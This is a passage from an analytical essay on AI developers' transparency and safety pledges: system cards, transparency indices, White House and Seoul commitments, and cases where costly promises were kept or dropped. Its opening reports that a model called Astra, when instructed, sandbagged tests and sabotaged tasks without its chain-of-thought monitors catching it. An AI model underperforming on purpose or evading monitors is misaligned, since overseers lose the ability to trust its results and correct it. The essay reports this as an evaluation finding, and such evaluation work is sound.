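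OpenAI also disclosed that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at hiding from the systems that monitor it, a finding that is harder to dismiss as advertising for a capable product. These systems read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. When OpenAI told Astra to evade them, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. Overall, OpenAI found less misbehaviour from Astra than from Sol, with about half as many serious warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

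OpenAI also publicly corrects its cards. Six days after the release, it added a warning that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable. Later that month, it changed some scores on a health test because it had set up the test wrongly.

By contrast, the card describes the training data in one sentence. OpenAI writes that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce the amount of personal information. The sections on risk could also be fuller. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, called the previous generation's card "a light read" that lacked much of what Anthropic includes in its own.

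Staged release has also changed, and OpenAI now stages access to a service it controls. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that on 26 June the company offered the models only to a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) for the wider launch on 9 July. A limited set of organisations got access to Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

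Stages measured in days leave little time for outside research, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* argues that such research needs weeks, months or even years. On the other hand, OpenAI can restrict a hosted model if something goes wrong. This is much harder once other people have the model's weights, as Stability AI, which makes image generators, learned in 2022. It planned to offer its Stable Diffusion model as a service first and publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

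The loss of research openness makes the risk reports harder to check. Anyone who doubted OpenAI's bias tests on GPT-2 could download the model and repeat them. Readers of the Astra card can test that model through a paid account, but OpenAI ran many of its tests on a version without the extra safeguards that customers get. Outsiders also cannot rerun the 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI worked with a security firm, Gray Swan, on one set of tests, but readers must take most of the other results on trust.

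### Measuring disclosure over time

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best available measure of how OpenAI's disclosure has changed. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions. A typical question in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) is whether the developer discloses the size of its model. The questions cover what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. In the 2025 edition, two researchers scored every answer separately and settled any disagreements, and the companies could then contest the results.

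| Edition | OpenAI | Average | Companies | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 48 | 37 | 10 | Researchers searched for public information |
| May 2024 | 49 | 58 | 14 | Same indicators, but companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 35 | 40.7 | 13 | 55 new indicators, 36 adapted and 9 unchanged |

No edition for 2026 appears to have come out by early December.

OpenAI's score fell 14 points between 2024 and 2025, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. In earlier editions, for example, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

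The change between 2023 and 2024 may be more informative, because both years used the same indicators. The average score rose by 21 points, largely because companies revealed new information in their reports. OpenAI's score rose by one point, so it went from 11 points above the average to 9 below it. The averages cover different sets of companies, but OpenAI also fell among the six that the researchers scored every year, from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025, ahead of only Meta.

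OpenAI also clearly disclosed less than before in a few cases. It named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, a trivial loss because the partnership with Microsoft was common knowledge. More importantly, the o3 card included much less than the GPT-4 card about how OpenAI used reviewers and automated systems to catch people who broke its rules, and how it warned, suspended or banned them. Reporting on risks has grown overall but has not improved in every respect.

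The scores by topic show the difference between the two kinds of openness. Each score is the percentage of indicators that OpenAI satisfied for o3 in 2025.

| Topic | OpenAI | Average |
|---|---|---|
| How it acquired training data | 8% | 31% |
| Properties of the data | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power | 0% | 26% |
| Basic information about the model | 0% | 38% |
| Risks | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 37% |
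| Monitoring after release | 71% | 43% |

OpenAI scored well below average on everything that would help somebody understand or rebuild its model, but well above average on risks and safeguards. It was one of four companies that tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, and one of three that reported how well their safeguards worked. Each topic has only a handful of indicators, so a single answer can move a score by 20 points or more, but the pattern is too consistent to be an accident. The index can't show how much OpenAI's reporting on risks has increased since 2023, because the researchers rewrote most of those questions, so the evidence for that increase comes from the cards.

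The index measures whether a company discloses something, and gives a point for publishing terms of use just as it does for publishing weights. A company's score therefore doesn't show whether it is careful or reckless. The index does help show what companies could disclose if they wanted to. IBM scored 95 in 2025 and answered every question about data and computing power. It also estimated that its Granite model had cost $10 million to build.

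Anthropic is a closer comparison than IBM, which arguably has less to lose from disclosure because its models are smaller and its business customers want to know what they are buying. Anthropic competes directly with OpenAI at the frontier and also keeps its weights secret. Like OpenAI, it disclosed nothing about computing power, and it told the researchers that it was protecting its competitive advantage. Yet it scored 11 points more than OpenAI and satisfied every indicator that OpenAI did except two, on rewards for people who report flaws and on deleting users' data. Competition may explain why neither company describes how it trains its models, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI disclosed less than Anthropic.

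## Did companies keep the pledges they later made to governments?

From 2023, AI developers also made pledges to governments. These are the first AI pledges that researchers have systematically scored promise by promise. We have only a handful of cases for judging the Partnership's tenets and OpenAI's charter, but for these pledges we can compare sixteen companies on the same questions.

### The White House commitments

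Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The table paraphrases the commitments and shows the number of questions passed by OpenAI, which scored highest, and Apple, which scored lowest.

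| What the companies promised | Questions | OpenAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, both internally and with outside experts | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5. Help people recognise sound and images made by AI | 4 | 4 | 0 |
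| 6. Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 8. Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 4 |

Some of the wording is very vague. For example, the seventh commitment includes "protecting children", which a company could do by stopping its model from generating abusive images or by monitoring how young children use its chatbot. The text does not specify how much of either would be enough.

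At first, the commitments also covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Taken literally, this allowed a company to skip red-teaming for any new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until laws covered the same issues. The privacy group EPIC pointed out in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the White House had not announced any way to hold the companies to account.

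### How the companies scored

For each question, Wang and colleagues looked for evidence in documents that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. A company passed if its documents showed that it had taken the step in question, and failed if the researchers did not find enough evidence. They ignored press reports and leaks, so each company had some control over its own score.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers, 30 for each of 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the scoring was better than guesswork but still involved a lot of judgement. The team blamed many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments.

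OpenAI's score is easy to work out from the table. Its passes on the eight commitments (3, 4, 2, 2, 4, 5, 3 and 2) add up to 25, and 25 out of 30 is 83 percent. It failed on five questions because the researchers did not find enough evidence that it:

- had a programme to detect threats from its own staff;
- reported its model's limitations;
- reported which uses its model was suitable for;
- gave its trust and safety team enough resources or authority;
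- helped citizens understand the technology.

Apple passed four questions, for a score of 13 percent. It earned one point by belonging to a government-run safety consortium that all sixteen companies had joined, and another by describing what its model could do. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, which may partly explain its low score.

Wang and colleagues report an average of 53 percent in the results of their published version, although the abstracts of different versions give 52 or 54 percent. No company passed every question.

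The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was 17 percent (one passage in the published version gives 23 percent). They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero and the average was 34 percent. The low scores on rewards are more surprising, because a company that offers them has good reason to advertise them.

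The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. The July signatories had slightly longer to prepare, but every company had at least fifteen months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the July signatories' existing business better. If so, the gap reflects which companies were willing to sign early more than the effect of signing.

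### Did the pledge change anything?

The study has no baseline from before the pledge, so it can measure whether companies complied but not whether the pledge changed what they did. Its search covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before the first companies signed, so a company could pass a question for something it did before signing, such as publishing the GPT-4 system card. All sixteen companies passed the question on reporting what their models can do, but companies with a product to sell would do that anyway. Estimating the pledge's effect would require at least scoring the same companies as of June 2023 and seeing which answers had changed.

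The pledge's clearest possible effect was on cooperation with government. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with governments, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. The pledge may have encouraged these agreements, but the government had also set up an institute that could do the testing, and fourteen other companies that made the same promise did not earn the point.

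The study also gives companies no credit for what they don't disclose. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and still score badly. A company with an excellent system for catching employees who try to steal its weights, for example, might sensibly say very little about it. The 17 percent therefore measures what companies disclose about their security, and their actual security could be much better.

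The need for secrecy doesn't justify all the low scores, however. For each of the three questions on protecting weights, at least one company passed, which suggests that others could disclose more without helping thieves. Anthropic keeps a public page that matches each of its promises to what it has done. Other companies claimed credit that the researchers didn't give them. Salesforce, for instance, cited its reward programme for reporting flaws without saying that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public documents as sharing information, but the researchers gave points on that commitment only for sharing more than was already public.

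Some of the study's questions did not suit the companies it scored. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for helping people recognise AI-made sound and images, but only eight made models that produce either, and many of the others passed automatically. Leaving out the four questions on this topic for the eight companies without such models lowers the overall average only slightly, from 53 to 50 percent. Other questions were unfairly hard, because the study marked companies that mostly do not develop models on how well they protect model weights.

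A company could also pass without doing the job well. Meta received a pass for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers knew about the encryption problem, but the White House had not set a minimum standard, so they gave credit for any constructive step that met their own.

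In Transformer's 2024 review, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar complaint about the reward programmes. Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that technically met the commitment but excluded important problems, such as ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment. They may have been more lenient, or OpenAI may have improved its programme.

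A rushed red-teaming test can also earn the same score as a careful one, because the White House commitments set no minimum time for testing. OpenAI passed all three questions on red-teaming, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

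### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies made a new set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later. The total had reached twenty by February 2025.

The main promise was to publish a safety framework, like the one OpenAI later used to rate Astra's hacking ability. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company would state the level at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each company had to publish the details before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

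This is much easier to check than a promise to protect children. On the day of the deadline, anyone could look at a company's website and see whether it had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the position in March 2025, a month after the deadline:

- Twelve had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one from xAI was a draft.
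- Two had published something else. IBM had summarised its existing rules for AI, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
- Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Sixty percent of the companies kept a clear promise with a fixed date, or slightly fewer if a draft does not count. The others seem to have felt little pressure to catch up, since the December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted the same twelve companies.

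The timing suggests that the Seoul pledge had some effect. It cannot have caused the first such policies, which a few companies began publishing in September 2023. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. They might have written frameworks eventually, since leading rivals already had them, but it is unlikely that all three finished that month by coincidence. This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the White House scores.

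The effect may still be small. A large company can easily publish a framework, and it chooses its own limits. If it sets them high enough, it never has to hold back a model. An article from the Federation of American Scientists, which METR lists among its resources, argues that the frameworks leave their risk thresholds too vague and are not cautious enough about reducing risks. METR says that listing a framework does not mean endorsing it.

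### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published its framework on time but had problems with another part of its pledges. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rivals on common tests by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card with it, Google's name for a report much like OpenAI's system cards.

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on major new models more powerful than the existing ones, covering safety tests and important limitations (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). It made similar promises under a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich countries and again in Seoul. Google had boasted about its lead, so it would be hard for it to argue that this model was not powerful enough to be covered.

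Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that there was no report yet because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google was trying the model out in a limited way and would publish a model card when it launched the finished product. But TIME pointed out that Google had already made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

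On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card with a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with details of its tests, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google also said that outsiders had tested the model but did not name them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI, an activist group, published the letter. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, lists its demands. The signatories wanted Google to:

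- count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it;
- publish safety reports on a set timetable;
- name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they tested it.

Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks, some of them by the UK's AI Security Institute. It also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were among the outside testers. But it acknowledged that it had given the institute access only after the release.

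Google has a fair argument about the delay, because the pledges set no deadline for publishing a report after a release. That is why the letter asked for a timetable. Still, three weeks is a long time when anyone can already use the model, and a promise to report on safety is worth much less if the report comes after people have started relying on the product.

Google's silence about outside testers is harder to defend. In Seoul, it had promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part in assessing its models. It could have kept this promise in April by saying that the British institute had not tested the model before release. That would have embarrassed Google but done it no other harm. The Seoul text excuses companies from disclosing sensitive commercial information in some cases, but a competitor would be unlikely to learn a trade secret from the name of a government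 institute.

The pledge did not make Google publish on time, but it gave journalists and politicians a text to quote. Google responded by claiming it had complied rather than dismissing the promise. The pressure may have led Google to publish the fuller report sooner, though the company had said from the start that one was coming.

The pressure was also uneven. xAI, which had signed the same pledge, released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by the end of August. Critics also thought Meta's report on Llama 4 was too short. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

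### The AI Safety Index

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies. The institute gave the panel evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The evidence came from public documents, news reports and a voluntary survey of the companies.

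| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

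Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower grade in the later one and only Meta got a higher one. Some of the changes look larger as letter grades than they were as scores. OpenAI lost its C+ because it scored 0.02 below the 2.3 minimum.

The Index has advantages over the White House study. It is updated twice a year, and its experts can judge how well a company does something, whereas the White House study could only record a pass or a fail. They can also use news reports, so a company cannot hide a scandal by leaving it off its website. But letter grades depend more on the judges' opinions. For instance, the panel counted companies' military work as a harm and criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". Someone who thinks AI companies should help their country's armed forces might give quite different grades.

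The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is not neutral either. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and low grades help its case that companies can't regulate themselves. One of the seven judges, Sneha Revanur, also leads an advocacy group, Encode. This does not make the grades wrong, and the institute publishes its evidence so that readers can check it. Readers may also mistake the grades for product safety ratings. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the grades do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

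The panel grades companies on what it considers good practice, whatever they have promised, so the grades do not directly measure whether companies keep their promises. They do allow a rough comparison between companies that signed the Seoul commitments and those that did not. The seven signatories averaged 1.45, and the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, averaged 0.67. But the gap comes mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reasons to invest in safety long before Seoul. Mistral signed and has the lowest score, so signing alone is weak evidence of how careful a company is.

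The panel did directly examine pledges by companies to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything lasting.

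## What happens to a pledge when keeping it becomes costly?

The theory of why companies might retreat from promises to pause predates those promises. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that competition can push AI companies to invest less in safety than they would prefer. If one company cuts its testing to launch sooner, its rivals fall behind unless they cut theirs too. If they all do, they may finish in the same order as before, but with riskier products.

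Drug companies also gain from launching first, but Askell and colleagues think they mostly avoid this kind of race because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for them. They expected these forces to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and many of the people it might harm, such as a defendant who stays in jail because of a biased risk score, aren't customers.

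### A pledge between two rivals

Suppose the chatbot company and its closest rival have both promised to spend three weeks red-teaming every new model, and each must decide whether to keep its promise. Askell and colleagues analyse this kind of choice with a table that uses letters for the value of each outcome. The table below uses made-up numbers instead, giving the value to the chatbot company first and to its rival second.

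| | Rival keeps the pledge | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the pledge | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Company breaks it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies have a reason to want the pledge, because each gets 3 if they both keep it and 2 if they both break it. But if the rival keeps it, the chatbot company gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival breaks it, the chatbot company gets 2 by breaking it too and 1 by keeping it. Whatever the rival does, the chatbot company gets 1 more by breaking the pledge. The rival faces the same choice, so they both break it and get 2 each.

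A penalty can make keeping the pledge the better choice. Suppose a company gains 1 by breaking its pledge but loses customers or staff worth 2 if outsiders catch it. The expected penalty is 2 multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so it exceeds the gain only if outsiders catch breaches more than half the time. If they catch 40 percent, for example, the expected penalty is 0.8 and the company still benefits from breaking the pledge. With a penalty of 10, any chance above 10 percent would be enough. A penalty of less than 1 would fail even if outsiders caught every breach.

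This is why disclosure matters, even though it punishes nobody by itself. If requiring the two companies to publish their testing logs raised the chance of detection from 40 to 60 percent, the same penalty would start to deter them.

Askell and colleagues also think openness helps companies to trust one another. Trust alone would not help in this example, because the chatbot company gains 1 by breaking the pledge whether or not its rival keeps it. But suppose customers prefer careful companies, so that a lone breaker gets 2.5 instead of 4. The chatbot company now does best by copying its rival. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps the pledge, the company can expect 1 + 2*p* from keeping it and 2 + 0.5*p* from breaking it, so keeping it is better if *p* is above two-thirds. Each company therefore has good reason to let its rival watch it test, and a rumour that one of them has stopped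 testing could end the pledge.

The analysis is deliberately pessimistic. Askell and colleagues don't believe that companies care only about profit, but they model them that way. They also assume that being first is valuable, although later entrants sometimes do better. Rivals also meet repeatedly, so each has a reason to build trust and avoid retaliation. The model is too simple in other ways. For example, a company might test for two weeks instead of three, and the two companies might disagree about whether that breaks the pledge.

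The example also leaves out the option of openly withdrawing a pledge. Everyone would then know, but the penalty may be small because the company has not lied to anybody.

### Six promises that became costly

| Promise or limit | Pressure | Outcome | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Rivals free to take such work | Dropped in February 2025 | Democracies should lead in AI |
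| OpenAI, 2023: 20 percent of its computing power for long-term safety research | Other teams needed the same chips | Reportedly never met | No immediate comment |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Rivals might not pause | Replaced in February 2026 | One company can't meet the hardest requirements alone |
| Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, 2020: limits on facial recognition for police | Lost sales | Sales stopped, at least for a time | Congress should set rules |
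| Anthropic: no use of its model for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Pentagon threatened to exclude it | Refused to give way in February 2026 and lost Pentagon work | Concern about these uses |
| OpenAI: its own safety standard for releases | A more capable model was nearly ready | Shelved the model in September 2026 | The model was not reliable enough |

These six well-known cases aren't a representative sample. Journalists may never learn that a company skipped its tests, and they have little to report when one quietly delays a launch to finish them. Companies also have a reason to publicise their sacrifices. Three promises that didn't hold and three cases in which companies made sacrifices therefore don't show that AI developers keep half of their costly promises.

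### Google's promise on weapons

Google's 2018 principles listed four kinds of AI application the company would not pursue, including weapons. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, reported that the list was still online on 30 January 2025. Google removed it on 4 February. It also dropped its promises to avoid technology likely to cause overall harm and uses that violate international law. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) cited a report that vaguer language had replaced these promises.

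*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that when journalists asked why Google had dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, a spokesperson sent them a blog post arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development". AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration.

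Google's explanation is a reason to work with democratic governments, but it was just as good a reason in 2018. Google could reply that AI had since become much more important to national security, but that doesn't explain why it needed to drop its promise about surveillance that violates international norms. A democracy could presumably lead in AI without such surveillance.

The promise may have constrained Google while it lasted. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. But Google also said that parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications, so it may have been unlikely to win anyway. Its employees had also forced it out of Project Maven months earlier, and managers may have worried more about another revolt than about breaking the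 promise.

By 2025 employees had less influence, or at least no protest reversed Google's decision. Reporters noticed the change almost immediately, but the penalty was some bad publicity, which Google evidently thought it could withstand.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had at the time. This looks like a good example of a pledge because it specified an amount and a recipient.

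About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI. In May 2024 the team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research.

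One person told Fortune that OpenAI had never settled whether the promise meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years", as Quartz also reported. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023, the team could expect 80 units over four years on the first reading and 20 on the second. A company that wanted to give the team less could choose the lower figure and say that it had kept its promise.

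The team may not have received even that much. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation as finding that the team got only 1 to 2 percent. The comparison is uncertain, because 2 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2024 could be a larger share of the smaller amount it had in 2023. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked for comment. It could have argued that it still had three years left, but dissolving the team made that argument much weaker.

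This case fits the two-company example better than Google's does, because outsiders couldn't count OpenAI's chips and learned of the shortfall only when people familiar with the team talked to reporters. Staff also imposed most of the penalty by leaving. Fortune (2024) named at least ten people who had left by August 2024, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Losing scarce researchers hurts a company, but they left too late to get the team its chips. If OpenAI had published the team's share of computing power every quarter, journalists could have asked about the shortfall while the team still existed.

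### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

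The promise seems to have changed what Anthropic did while keeping it was manageable. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. All this is Anthropic's own assessment, and it would have had some reason to build such filters anyway. But a deadline in a published policy could plausibly have made the work more urgent.

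The next levels looked much harder. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version and gave three reasons:

- Its tests could no longer settle whether a model was dangerous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone build a weapon. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
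- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety, so Anthropic could not count on rules that would hold its rivals to the same standard.
- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that it was not yet possible to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reported. In terms of the two-company example, it feared getting a payoff of 1 while less careful rivals got 4.

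The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now sets public goals, which it describes as "nonbinding", and grades its own progress towards them. It also promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to have outside experts review the reports in certain circumstances. These reports could make a broken promise easier to detect, but the new policy makes fewer promises than the old one.

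thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers think Anthropic has broken its commitments, and that some now consider every developer's safety promises worthless. The second conclusion is too strong, given the filters. On the first, Anthropic can say that it always described the policy as one that would change, and that it changed the policy openly before reaching the higher levels. It also says that it could have kept the old structure by defining the remaining safeguards so loosely that compliance was easy, and rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

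These are fair points about honesty, but they don't help anyone who was relying on the pause. If a company can rewrite a promise as soon as it expects keeping it to hurt, the promise will only hold the company to things it finds tolerable. No law required Anthropic to keep the old version, and neither its staff nor the public stopped the change. Anthropic had issued three further versions by the end of May.

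A conditional promise would be less risky for the company that makes it. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check carefully that the situation had changed. Such a clause protects a careful company from falling behind, but one reckless developer could then lead all the others to lower their standards.

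### Facial recognition and the police

Amazon, IBM and Microsoft made different promises when they stopped selling facial recognition to American police in June 2020. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition altogether. Amazon announced a one-year pause, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a national law. Amazon and Microsoft both said Congress should set rules.

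Microsoft had called for regulation since 2018. Askell and colleagues use its position to illustrate their argument that a company may not recover what it spends on safeguards against misuse if nobody holds it or its rivals liable for the harm.

Protesters and campaigners pressed the companies to stop selling, and the companies made their promises in response. In the other cases, companies came under pressure to break promises they had already made. Here the constraint came mostly from the public.

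The pledges may have mattered more after the protests faded. In 2021 Amazon extended its pause until further notice. It may have felt bound by its pledge, or it may simply have seen that there was still no national law and that the bad publicity from resuming sales would outweigh the revenue.

The three companies acted within four days of one another, which probably also made the decision easier, because none of them would lose its police customers to the other two. However, specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI kept selling to police.

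### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

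Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events as the court later described them. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also cover other companies' use of Claude in their Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose more than its own contract.

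Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the department's views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other law. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

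Amodei's own convictions are a more likely cause of this refusal than a pledge, perhaps along with concern about what employees and other customers would think. The two limits were contract terms, which Anthropic could have given up by agreeing to new ones, and nobody outside the company could have forced it to keep them. A public position on weapons and surveillance may have helped by making a retreat more embarrassing.

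The government was also punishing the company for holding its position, which the two-company example leaves out. If a government imposes a penalty of 1 on any company that keeps its pledge, breaking the pledge is worth 2 more than keeping it, instead of 1. If the penalty for getting caught breaking it is still 2, a company never does better by keeping its pledge, even if outsiders catch every violation.

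Hegseth issued the ultimatum the same day Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. In one week the company gave up a promise that nobody was forcing it to abandon and defended two limits at great expense, possibly because losing military customers costs money but doesn't stop it from training its next model, whereas a pause would. The limits were also clearer than the policy's thresholds. Anthropic knew the Pentagon was asking it to permit mass surveillance, but often couldn't tell whether a model had become dangerous enough to require new safeguards.

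### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

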